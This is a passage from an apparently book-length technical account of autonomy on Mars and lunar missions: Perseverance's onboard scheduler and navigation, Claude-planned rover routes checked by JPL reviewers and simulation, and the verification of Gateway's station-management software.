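### From half an hour to a whole sol

JPL gave the planner control in small steps. In July and November 2022, the planner ran the full copy of the rover on Earth, and the second test included a drive. Waldram reports that the planner then had three trials on Mars between May and July 2023. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleeping, waking, heating and communication sessions. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work.

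A rehearsal in August 2023 combined the rover copy with real shifts, tools and procedures. The team only partly met the objective concerning heating that continued from one plan into the next, but met all the others.

Operators began writing lists with limits on 25 August, about six weeks before the rover started using them to make its own decisions. In the first phase, after the planner took over in October, the team let it stretch, shrink and shift activities but not change their order. In the second phase, the planner could also reorder activities within the operators' limits, start drives early and fit in optional activities. The last feature the operators wanted came into use in May 2024.

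The gradual release reduced the risk at each step and let the team gather evidence from Mars before widening the planner's authority. It also took longer, and the first phase delivered only part of the benefit because strict limits on the order of activities left the planner fewer choices.

### How operators learned to trust it

More than 150 people took a seven-session training course before the planner went into service. For about the first six months, every shift included an expert on the planner. Scientists worried that the planner would disrupt their observations, so the team stressed that the scientists still controlled what each activity contained and when it could run.

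The planner runs between 5 and 55 times a sol, and each run involves many intermediate steps. Sending all of them to Earth would take up too much of the radio link, so the rover sends a summary of each schedule, with the state of every activity and the conditions before and after. Engineers can then reproduce a run on the ground by feeding those conditions into the same scheduling code, and see every step.

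Operators can also preview a sol with Copilot, the scheduler on the ground. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) says that Copilot uses the same core algorithm as the rover's scheduler, so it can predict what the rover will do with a given plan.

At first, the team wanted to simulate all the ways a sol might unfold and remove the bad ones before sending the plan. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl et al., 2025) explains why the team settled for simulating the most likely sol and reacting to problems when they happen. Ordinary working rules exclude many of the possibilities. For instance, most cameras work only in daylight, and some instruments cannot operate at the same time. The operators also avoid plans in which the rover might do entirely different work depending on how the morning goes. The approach seems reasonable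 for a rover, but it delays some of the checking until after a plan runs and depends on fault protection to catch whatever the simulation leaves out.

The planner usually starts an activity as early as operators allow, even when waiting for the day to warm up would save energy. This surprised experienced operators, who expected it to choose times that save energy. Hazelrig and colleagues found it easier to teach people about this behaviour than to make the planner more sophisticated, and the team built a ground tool that narrows the permitted times to save energy.

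Another problem affected activities that needed heating first and whose start times could shift by less than about 15 minutes. If heating took slightly longer than expected, the activity missed its last permitted start and the planner dropped it. The ground software now adds an artificial activity that wakes the rover and starts heating 20 minutes earlier. This restores some of the margin the planner was supposed to remove and uses some extra energy.

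The team had also agreed in advance to reconsider the planner if planning shifts repeatedly ran too long, if the ground simulator left a gap in checking commands, or "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". The last condition was worded informally, but it concerned the part of the system most likely to cause trouble.

### What went wrong in flight

Gaines describes five flaws in the planner's flight software during its first year, two of which led to a lost activity. In one case, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of the software. In the other, operators took the unusual step of starting a plan through a relay orbiter, and the rover rejected the file.

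Waldram counts 25 anomalies by the start of 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission over the same period. His number is higher because it includes ground tools, procedures and anything else that was new. Six of the 25 involved failed activities. He attributes one and a half of those to the planner's software, three and a half to heating information and one to a ground process. The halves apparently stand for shared causes.

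Most of the lost activities came from the heating information that people and ground tools gave the planner, and fewer came from the planner's own code. A proof that the scheduler always finishes does not rule out a wrong heating table. The team had prepared the heating information with new scripts that still needed checking by hand. The August 2023 rehearsal had also fallen short on heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner.

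None of these anomalies forced operators to abandon the planner. They have used fixed timetables only when the Sun blocked communications, during software updates and in safe mode. By the 3/T bound, 656 sols without a forced return to timetables imply a rate of no more than about one forced return in 220 sols, at 95 percent confidence. The usual objection to this calculation is that test conditions differ from real ones. That objection is weaker here than in most of the cases so far, because the data come from real operations over slightly more than a Martian year. However, the software and its permitted uses changed during that time, so the 656 sols are not one uniform test.

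### How much the rover gained

The planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to a paper reported in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026). In the same week, three members of the planner's team wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

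In an earlier informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7 percent to the rover's direct activities. One scientist was pleased when the planner had the rover film dust devils two hours early, at a better time for seeing them. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year or so, and up to 75 metres on a single drive. The total is roughly 6 percent of the 13 kilometres Perseverance drove with the planner up to late January 2025.

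Chien considers another effect more valuable. A rover that ends the sol with more charge needs fewer sols to recharge, so a long series of steps, such as studying a rock and then drilling it, takes less time.

The planner's effect on SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds with an ultraviolet laser, is mixed. Chien and Gaines report better measurements because the rover no longer heats the instrument beyond its ideal temperature while waiting for a fixed start time. Waldram, however, lists SHERLOC among the parts of the rover that fit badly with flexible scheduling, since it tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures. Both can be true if the planner improves the instrument's temperature on most sols but needs special handling to keep it within that range on the others.

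Part of the saved energy goes to waste. The battery's capacity is limited, and operators plan with a model that predicts less charge than the rover will actually have, so they leave out work it could have done. Optional activities can use some of this energy because operators do not count them in the energy forecast and the planner runs them only if there is enough charge. Hazelrig and colleagues say the mission still uses three power models that it has not reconciled.

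### How much of the gain came from the planner

There was no second Perseverance on a fixed timetable to compare with. A comparison of the rover before and after October 2023 would also pick up changes in terrain, season and scientific targets, improvements in other software, and the operators' growing experience. Some changes, such as the yearly fall in the generator's output, would hide the planner's effect. Others came from the same project but not from the software on the rover. For example, new ground tools helped shorten planning shifts, and operators could have used some of these tools with fixed timetables.

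How much time the planner saves also depends on the schedule it is compared with. The planner recovers time that operators lost by adding generous margins. With several years of data on how long drives and heating take, they could have reduced some of those margins without the planner. They would still have needed some margin, because a fixed timetable has to allow for bad days, whereas the planner can adjust to each day.

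The 7.7 percent figure could overstate the planner's contribution, because operators might have included some of the optional activities in an ordinary plan, or understate it, because the figure leaves out the recharging sols that the planner avoided. It also counts all activities equally, although a short film of the sky is worth much less to the mission than a rock core.

Engineers could measure idle time and energy much more convincingly. For every sol since October 2023, the rover has recorded how long each activity took. Engineers could put those durations into the fixed timetable that operators would have written and calculate when the rover would have gone to sleep. Any difference from the actual sleep time would come from the planner alone, apart from small effects of time of day on heating. They could estimate extra driving distance in a similar way, because a drive that starts half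 an hour early and stops at the same deadline has half an hour more to cover ground. Science productivity is harder to measure because nobody knows what the scientists would have requested with less energy available.

A gain of around 10 percent is plausible, because the 7.7 percent from optional activities excludes some benefits. It also fits JPL's forecast that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols, or 7 percent, although the planner entered service with only about 70 sols of that mission left. Almost all of these figures come from the people who built or ran the planner, and they are much stronger evidence that it was a useful improvement than of any exact percentage.

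### What a faster processor would change

NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing project is developing a successor to processors like the RAD750. In 2022, the agency chose Microchip Technology to build it, with a target of at least 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. Perseverance will keep its old processor, but a later rover could use the new one.

With the full 100-fold speedup, a scheduling run that now takes 6 seconds would take about 0.06 seconds. The commit window could then shrink to almost nothing, which would remove the reason for adjusting it and the need for the feature JPL dropped. The new chip also has several processor cores, so the scheduler would no longer have to share one with the steering software. Engineers would have to check that tasks running simultaneously on separate cores did not interfere with one another, which is a harder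 version of the problem that stopped the Remote Agent.

The effect on the size of plans would be smaller. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of activities, a processor 100 times as fast can handle only

100^(1/3) ≈ 4.6

times as many activities in the same time. Backtracking would benefit even less in the worst case. A search that has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices doubles in length with each new choice, and since 2^7 = 128, a hundredfold increase in speed pays for fewer than seven more.

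A faster chip would remove only some of the reasons for keeping the planner simple. JPL replaced the root-finding routine partly to guarantee that the scheduler would finish, and left other features switched off because they would need too much testing, and both reasons would still apply. A planner that used the extra capacity to consider more activities and more ways of arranging them would probably produce better schedules, but its testers would have many more cases to cover.

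## Driving on Mars, and routes written by a language model

Perseverance's onboard planner schedules its drives, and people at JPL draw the routes. A program on the rover, AutoNav, steers around obstacles along the way. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, draw the route instead. Language models can give wrong answers that sound confident, so the case for using one here depends on the checks on its routes before the rover drives.

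### Who decides what in a drive

Operators called rover planners set out each drive by placing waypoints on a map, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter. AutoNav finds a way from one waypoint to the next. It photographs the ground ahead with two cameras and builds a 3D map from the differences between the images. It then scores many possible paths by how long they would take and how rough the ground is, and rejects any that would tilt the rover too far or scrape its underside on a rock. The rover follows the best remaining path for a short distance, then repeats the process. If no path is safe, the rover stops and waits for instructions.

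Earlier rovers had to pause to process their pictures before each stretch of driving. Perseverance has a second computer that processes pictures while the rover drives, as project manager Steven Lee explains in The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance Perseverance had driven in each of its main modes by 11 December 2025:

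| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Chooses its own path round obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows a path from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows a path from Earth and ignores any terrain analysis | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

They also state that more than 90 percent of all driving was autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) probably explains the difference, because it gives the 90 percent as the share of the distance for which AutoNav was used to "execute or evaluate" the drive. On some drives, AutoNav assessed the ground while the rover followed a path sent from Earth. AutoNav chose the path for about three-quarters of the distance.

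The 90 percent figure was still current in October 2026. Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers NASA landed in 2004, used an early version of AutoNav for about 5 percent of their driving, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. On 11 October, Perseverance drove 91.31 metres and passed Opportunity's total of 45.16 kilometres, the previous record for any vehicle on another world (JPL's *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*). The rover's longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 metres of it.

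AutoNav can also be too cautious. JPL originally limited it to slopes of 16 degrees, based on how a test copy of the Curiosity rover performed in pure sand. For two months in 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that operators could not use AutoNav. Engineers then changed the limits, after Monte Carlo studies showed that the changes would not harm AutoNav's overall performance. They also wrote new driving software, but could not finish testing it on the full-size copy of Perseverance because another team had removed some of the copy's motors for endurance tests. JPL installed the software in August 2025 with the untested features switched off.

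### The hazard AutoNav cannot see

AutoNav detects hazards by their shape. It is good at finding large rocks and steep slopes, but NASA notes that it does not detect sand on its own, so rover planners have to mark sandy areas as keep-out zones.

A driving mistake can end a mission. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never moved again. It could no longer turn its solar panels towards the winter Sun, and it stopped communicating in March 2010. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* mentions the sand trap in explaining why route planning takes so much care.

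People also misjudge sand. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground the rover had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives stopped early. The rover eventually got up on a rockier route, helped by driving backwards and across the slope.

Those drives stopped early because the rover measures its own slip. Its visual odometry software tracks rocks and other features between pictures to work out how far the rover has moved, then compares that with how far the wheels have turned. At another sandy site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 percent, so a metre of wheel travel moved the rover less than 6 centimetres, and the scientists gave up on the site. A slip limit can keep a rover from digging itself in, but it takes effect only after the wheels are in the sand.

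Visual odometry needs features to track, as Ingenuity's navigation did. It has worked 99.83 percent of the time on Perseverance, but one bland stretch of 75 metres caused 42 percent of its failures. Operators got the rover across by requiring only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They could do this because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward, a margin the helicopter did not have.

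### Why a long drive makes the rover stop

Each visual odometry measurement has a small error, and the errors add up. On long drives, the rover's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The keep-out zones are fixed to a map made from orbit, so an error in the rover's estimated position also makes its estimated distance from the zones wrong. The software therefore enlarges every zone as the uncertainty grows. Eventually, the zones on either side of a narrow passage meet and the rover stops, even if it is in the middle of the passage, as happened on sol 385.

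As an example, suppose that a 3-metre-wide rover has to pass between two keep-out zones 20 metres apart. If its position is uncertain by u metres in any direction, it needs a gap of

2u + 3 metres,

so the passage closes once u reaches 8.5 metres. After a 159-metre drive in February 2026, the rover's uncertainty was 8.4 metres. If uncertainty always grew at that rate, this passage would close after about 160 metres. The rover's position was actually wrong by only about 1.3 metres on that drive, so it would have stopped with plenty of room on both sides.

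Until 2026, only people could reset the rover's uncertainty about its position. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, specialists matched it to orbital images, and operators sent back the position with the next drive. This process could take a day or more. Earlier rovers worked the same way. *Lunar Rover Localization Using Craters as Landmarks* (Matthies, Daftry and colleagues, 2022) explains that operators kept autonomous drives short so that accumulated position error could not carry a rover into a known hazard. As of February 2026, the farthest Perseverance had driven without human review was 699.9 metres, over three sols.

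### Matching a panorama to the map

Mars Global Localization lets the rover do the matching itself. It resembles the system that guided Perseverance's landing, but it has to compare pictures taken from the ground with pictures taken from orbit:

1. The rover finds the Sun to correct its estimate of which way it is facing.
2. It takes five overlapping pairs of pictures that cover the full circle around it.
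3. The software calculates the distance to points in each pair and redraws the scene as if from directly above, with one layer for brightness and another for height.
4. It slides both layers over the orbital map, within about 30 metres of the estimated position, and takes the place where they fit best.

The pictures and the map show the ground under different light. Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, reduce the effect of this difference with a modified census transform, which describes each pixel by comparing its brightness with that of its neighbours. A rock brighter than the soil around it then gets much the same description at noon and in the late afternoon.

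The team tested the method on 264 panoramas from earlier stops. Its positions were typically within 0.36 metres of the ones specialists had found by hand, and 99 percent were within 0.93 metres. None was badly wrong, so by the 3/n bound the chance of a bad match is below about 1.1 percent per stop, at 95 percent confidence. But all 264 panoramas came from inside Jezero Crater, which the rover has since left.

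The specialists also used orbital images, so the test could not reveal an error in the map. Such an error matters less than it might seem because the rover needs to know where it is relative to the keep-out zones, which people drew on the same map.

### Guarding against a confident wrong match

A wrong match could be worse than none. Without a match, the rover allows for a position error of 8 metres and keeps well away from the zones. After a wrong match, it allows for only 1.5 metres, so it shrinks the zones and may drive into the sand they were meant to exclude.

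The computer is one possible cause of error. The matching would take too long on the main computers, so it runs on a commercial phone processor that Perseverance had used to communicate with Ingenuity. This processor isn't protected against radiation, which can change bits in its memory. The team therefore runs the matching twice, restarting the processor in between, and has one of the radiation-hardened main computers compare the answers.

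The first full tests on Mars were in shadow mode. In January 2025, the two answers differed by a millimetre, and the rover rejected them because the rule then required identical answers. Engineers traced the problem to damaged memory cells and wrote software to avoid them. But cells kept failing, so the team relaxed the rule to allow a difference of 10 centimetres, still far smaller than any error that would endanger the rover.

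The rover first used the result on 2 February 2026. One attempt failed because of a corrupted image, but the next two agreed exactly. The rover moved its position estimate by 1.27 metres and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. A second use on 16 February moved the estimate by 35 centimetres.

Running the software twice does little to guard against the other possible cause, ground that looks alike in two places. Given the same pictures and map, the program will make the same mistake both times, a common-cause failure like DART's. Nash and colleagues list other checks that do help. The software rejects a match if either of two confidence scores is too low, and it rejects any correction above a set size. A wrong match a few metres away could still pass both checks, and this seems most likely on evenly spaced sand ripples. The 264 test stops are the main evidence that such errors are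 rare, so the test would be worth repeating on panoramas from outside the crater.

A rejected match does no harm, because the rover keeps its old position estimate and stops earlier than it would if the match were accepted. The system removes only the limit that position error sets on the length of a drive. JPL claims that it allows "potentially unlimited" drives, but the rover still needs a map, a route and enough energy.

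### Claude's two routes

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints from Claude. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

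Anthropic adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for Spirit and Opportunity. Claude did this work on Earth and never controlled the rover. JPL could have discarded Claude's routes and drawn its own.

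These were the first drives on Mars for which a generative model chose the waypoints. In its headline, JPL called them the first AI-planned drives on Mars, but AutoNav had been planning paths there for years, and NASA counts that kind of software as AI too.

### The checks between the model and the wheels

JPL's rover planners reviewed the routes and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In one place, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the planners divided that part of the route more finely.

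This correction was more than "minor", because AutoNav cannot detect sand on its own. It also conflicts with JPL's announcement that the route was made without input from human route planners and that Claude used the same images and data they rely on. If Anthropic's account is right, the planners had better images than Claude and used them to change the route.

The engineers also ran the drive commands through JPL's digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings that the real rover would report during a drive. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted hazards along the route. It probably did both, since Anthropic describes it as the simulation the mission uses every day. This daily use is a reason to trust the simulation, because engineers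 have been able to compare its predictions with many real drives.

The figure of 500,000 counts the values that engineers checked, not separate tests, and many of those values probably have little to do with the ground. A simulation can also catch only the hazards in its terrain model. The orbital images show about 25 centimetres per pixel, so a smaller rock may not appear. Soft sand and firm soil can have the same height and slope. If the planners had simulated the climb up Summerland Trail with the soil they expected, the simulation would have shown an easy drive.

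The last check was AutoNav. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths as it moves, and a separate image shows its track differing from the route Claude had planned. The rover could therefore steer round a rock that Claude had missed. It averaged about 98 metres an hour, close to its usual speed with AutoNav.

These checks protect the rover much better against some mistakes than others. Suppose that one route in 20 crosses a dangerous rock, that reviewers miss one such rock in 10, and that AutoNav misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the rover hits a rock on

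0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or one route in 200,000.

Now suppose that one route in 20 crosses dangerous sand instead. If neither the simulation nor AutoNav can detect it, the rover drives into the sand on

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one route in 200.

The numbers are invented, but they show what JPL should check most carefully. The second case depends almost entirely on the reviewers, because after their review only the slip limit can stop the rover.

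### What two drives can show

The drives show that a fallible model can do useful work when its output is short and easy to check. At ten metres per segment, the longer route had about 25 waypoints, few enough for a planner to inspect one by one. Reviewers could check the waypoints themselves and in the simulator without trusting Claude or knowing how it had chosen them. They also had time to check, and rejecting the route would have done little harm. None of these conditions would hold for a model that steered the rover directly, or for one that wrote thousands of lines of flight software overnight.

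They reveal very little about how often Claude draws a bad route. If p is the chance that a drive fails, the chance of two successes in a row is (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.05, as in the 3/T bound, gives

p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

Two successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The drives also tested Claude, the reviewers, the simulator and AutoNav together, so even a hundred successful drives would not show how good Claude's own routes were.

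JPL could measure that without risking the rover, because it has years of orbital images, human routes and records of what happened on each drive. Engineers could have Claude plan hundreds of those drives again, using only the information available before each drive and not the records of the drive itself. Planners could then mark every change they would have insisted on. The Mars Global Localization team ran a similar test on its 264 old panoramas before using the system on Mars. Neither JPL's announcement nor Anthropic's gives results from such a test for Claude.

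Anthropic, which sells Claude, also reports that JPL's engineers expect it to halve the time needed to plan a route. JPL's announcement gives no figure and says only that such tools could reduce operators' workload. The forecast is plausible because checking a route is often quicker than drawing one. But planners would save less time if they checked a route as carefully as they would have drawn it, and checking less carefully would weaken the only check likely to catch sand in advance.

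Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by more than half, and that budget cuts let JPL replace only 40 percent of them. A smaller team benefits more from the time that automatic route planning saves, but it also has fewer experienced people to review the routes. New planners who mostly review routes and rarely draw them may never learn to recognise a bad one.

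In October 2026, ten months after the drives, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations still described the team as exploring generative AI for route planning (Verma, 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*). This suggests that its use had not become routine.

### Using a language model to explain a plan

*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which conventional software plans the route and a language model explains it to scientists. NASA's VIPER mission, a planned rover search for ice near the Moon's south pole, supported the work. The language model can look up mission documents and run the planner again under different conditions, but it cannot override the planner. Its answers were faithful to the planner's results 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.7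 percent for the same model without those tools. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders in 87.8 percent of cases.

Ho and colleagues argue that people are more likely to trust a model used in this way, because it does not directly influence the planner's decisions. It could still influence the scientists' decisions, because they need to understand a plan before they approve it. About one answer in 11 was not faithful to the planner, and no simulator can test an explanation as JPL tested Claude's waypoints. The assistant was consistent when asked for a single fact or a new run of the planner, but much less so when asked why the planner had done something. For example, some answers wrongly described the planner as using uncertainty about the ice only to break ties. A scientist who relied on such an answer could approve a plan for the wrong reason, even if the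 planner had worked correctly.

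## Gateway and the control of a station that is usually empty

Gateway was to be a small space station in orbit around the Moon, with astronauts aboard for about one month a year. For the rest of the year, software would have had to manage its power, heat and air and respond to faults, sometimes without help from the ground. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center led the work on this software, called the Vehicle System Manager, and tried to check it partly by mathematical proof. NASA suspended Gateway in March 2026, so the software has never run a station.

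### Many builders and few visitors

Anderson, Fuller and Olansen (2023), in *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration*, report that Maxar was to build the power and propulsion module and Northrop Grumman was to build HALO, the first living quarters. The European Space Agency was to supply two more modules, one with Japanese life support, and Canada was to supply a robotic arm. Builders could reuse much of their own older software if it could exchange commands and reports with the Vehicle System Manager.

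The modules depended on one another. The power module had to supply the rest of the station with at least 32 kilowatts, or 24 while its electric thrusters were running. Heat removal would usually be a tighter limit than power. HALO had only the radiators that fitted on its hull, so it was to pass some of its heat to the European living quarters, which had larger radiators that unfolded. A fault in one module could therefore overheat another.

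*An Autonomous Power Controller for the NASA Human Deep Space Gateway* points out that people on the ground control the International Space Station's power and other core systems in near real time. A radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so controllers could have run Gateway in much the same way most of the time. Badger, Strawser and Claunch concede in *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control* that, because of this short delay, Gateway was not the hardest case. NASA wanted an autonomous station partly to save on ground staff and partly to prepare for Mars, where a ship built for a crew may stand empty for years.

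According to Anderson and Badger (2024), in *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, the final version of the software was to run the station for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even after failures. The first version would have focused on faults. For navigation, however, the original design needed regular updates from Earth to maintain the station's orbit.

### The suspended programme and its software

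NASA announced in March 2026 that it would build a base on the Moon and suspend work on the station. It plans to reuse the power module to test nuclear-electric propulsion, according to hashmag.gr's *Η NASA ζήτησε από τη Northrop Grumman να σταματήσει την εργασία*, a Greek news report. In June, РБК-Україна's *Місячна база під загрозою*, citing Ars Technica, reported that work on HALO had stopped too, though neither NASA nor Northrop Grumman had directly confirmed a stop order.

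Darth Sahara (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Gateway не построят как планировали* that Northrop Grumman will build three demonstration missions with power, communications and control systems from HALO. As of mid-August, NASA had not made a final decision on reusing HALO, according to Space Daily's *The Moon's south pole can spend days in darkness* (2026).

It is unclear whether those control systems include the Vehicle System Manager. HALO was to carry two of the three computers that ran the manager, but the software belongs to a different part of the programme from the module's controls. The manager's design would suit a lunar base, which will also have parts from several builders and may be empty between crews.

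### Commands go down and reports go up

The Vehicle System Manager sat at the top of a hierarchy. It gave goals to a manager in each module, which commanded subsystems such as power and life support. Each level handled the faults it could and passed the rest up. Badger and colleagues give an example in which a circuit trips and cuts the power to an air monitor and some experiments:

1. The power software detects the trip and reports it to the module manager.
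2. The life-support software detects that the air monitor has stopped. It cannot tell whether the monitor is broken or has lost power, so it reports the problem too.
3. The module manager has both reports. It tells the life-support software to wait while the power software resets the circuit.
4. If the circuit trips again because one experiment is drawing too much current, the module manager turns that experiment off and orders another reset.

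If the problem started with power generation, which was in another module, it would go up to the Vehicle System Manager.

Subsystems could not request data from each other. Only the manager above them could combine their reports, so the life-support software needed no model of the power system. This made each part simpler to check but slowed some responses. Going through the full chain was too slow for refuelling, because a leak in one module might require another to close a valve at once. Anderson and colleagues therefore considered direct data links between modules for such cases.

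A prototype from NASA's Ames Research Center shows the kind of decision the top level would make. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated burn that changes the station's orbit. Two independent control paths lead to the main engine. If one fails, the burn can go ahead on the other, without a backup. If both fail, the software switches to smaller engines, which take an hour instead of four minutes, and reschedules the tasks that depend on when the burn ends.

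The smaller backup engines need 90 minutes of heating. The plan always includes this heating because the main engine might fail when it is too late to begin it. The prototype detected the faults and replanned in every scenario its developers tried, but they did not consider faults in the backup engines.

### Passing control between software, ground and crew

People on the ground were to write and check a timeline of tasks, then send it to the station. With nobody aboard and no active ground control, the software would carry out the timeline alone. With a crew aboard and full monitoring from Earth, it could only give advice. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) describe intermediate settings in which astronauts and controllers share control with the software.

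Badger and colleagues call this an "autonomy dial". It changed only which commands the software could issue by itself. The software kept analysing data, planning and reporting at every setting, so a crew taking over would have had an up-to-date account of the station's condition.

A handover in the middle of a repair would still be risky. Suppose the software has turned off a faulty experiment and is about to reset its circuit. An astronaut who takes control and turns the experiment back on will trip the circuit again. The crew needs to know both what the software has done and what it was about to do.

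### Contracts between components

Testing the whole station was difficult because its modules would be finished years apart. The Johnson team therefore used assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption is true. Engineers can check each component against its own contract, then check that the contracts are compatible.

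Take a power manager and a living module. Let D be the station's total demand for power, P the power that reaches the module, and T the module's temperature. The numbers are invented, apart from the 24-kilowatt limit. The power manager's contract is

if D ≤ 24 kW, then P ≥ 2 kW.

The module's contract is

if P ≥ 2 kW, then 18 °C ≤ T ≤ 27 °C.

The first guarantee is exactly what the second contract assumes, so together they give

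if D ≤ 24 kW, then 18 °C ≤ T ≤ 27 °C.

This property of the combined system appears in neither contract. The module's builder did not need to know anything about solar panels, and NASA could replace the power manager with any other that met the same contract.

The limit on demand is still an assumption. Suppose the living module also guarantees to draw no more than 2 kilowatts, and the only two other users guarantee to stay below 12 and 9 kilowatts. Total demand then cannot exceed 23 kilowatts, so the temperature is safe without any further assumption about demand.

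Each guarantee has to imply the assumption that relies on it. A guarantee of 2 kilowatts averaged over an hour would not be enough for a module that assumes 2 kilowatts continuously. HAMR, a toolkit for building embedded systems, includes proofs that the two sides of each connection match. Its system-level proof takes the components' contracts as given, so each component needs a separate proof that it meets its contract. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the early design of a spacecraft mission and an aircraft's cooling system.

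### False and circular assumptions

The module's contract above omits its builder's assumption that heat could escape. If a docked lander blocks the module's radiators, the module can receive its 2 kilowatts and still overheat. The guarantee is therefore false, even though the reasoning from it is valid. This omission would have been serious on Gateway, where heat was usually the tighter limit.

Circular contracts fail in another way. Suppose the power manager's computer is inside the living module and works only at a safe temperature. The contracts become

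if T is safe, then P ≥ 2 kW;

if P ≥ 2 kW, then T is safe.

Both contracts are true of a working station, but they are also true of a frozen station with no power, because neither assumption holds there and so neither component has to deliver anything. The contracts therefore cannot prove that the station is safe.

Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by adding time and a starting point. Suppose that a safe temperature so far guarantees power for the next minute, and that power so far guarantees a safe temperature for the next minute. If the station starts warm and powered, both conditions hold indefinitely. But one unexpected power cut ends these guarantees, and the contracts don't ensure that the station recovers. The builders would need another contract, for example that the module stays warm for six hours without power and that the power manager can restart within four.

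### Turning English into logic

A proof is only as useful as the requirement it proves. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier call writing specifications the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*. Engineers usually write requirements in English, which can be ambiguous. Proof tools need those requirements in formal logic, which many engineers cannot read.

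NASA's Ames Research Center developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to connect the two. Users write in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. For example:

When temperature < 18 the heater_manager shall within 10 seconds satisfy heater_on.

FRET translates such a sentence into temporal logic, which can express statements about the order and timing of events. In simplified form, the result is

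G(c → F[0,10] heater_on).

Here c is true at the moment the temperature drops below 18 degrees, G means "at all times", and F[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". FRET also explains the meaning in words and diagrams, so the author can compare it with what they intended.

The formula probably doesn't capture what the author intended, because a heater that comes on for one second and then switches off satisfies it while the module freezes. The requirement should be that the heater stays on until the module is warm. Translation makes such a gap easier to notice, but a person still has to notice it, and no translation can show whether 18 degrees is the right limit.

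### What the Johnson team checked

Julia Badger led the Vehicle System Manager project at Johnson. Her group's early framework checked simple contracts while the software ran. If incoming data broke an assumption, a component could either stop and report the source of the problem or switch to a simpler mode that kept its safety guarantees but gave up some performance.

The group tried the framework in two simulations. In the first, the power fault described above disabled the air monitor as an Orion capsule approached. A flight rule required the capsule to wait if the station's air was unacceptable. The software paused the approach, turned off the faulty experiment, restored the monitor and let Orion continue. In the second, a slow coolant leak made the air more humid. The station raised its temperature in response, which strained a weakening battery. The software worked as expected in both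 simulations. The contract checks also caught errors during development, but Badger and colleagues do not list or count them, so it is hard to judge what the contracts added to ordinary testing.

*Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, by Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, describes how the team wrote contracts from the main ways people would use the station, then broke them down into contracts for components. The team expressed these in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and used a model checker to search the design for deadlocks and for results that depended on which process ran first. An error of this kind had caused the Remote Agent to fail in flight.

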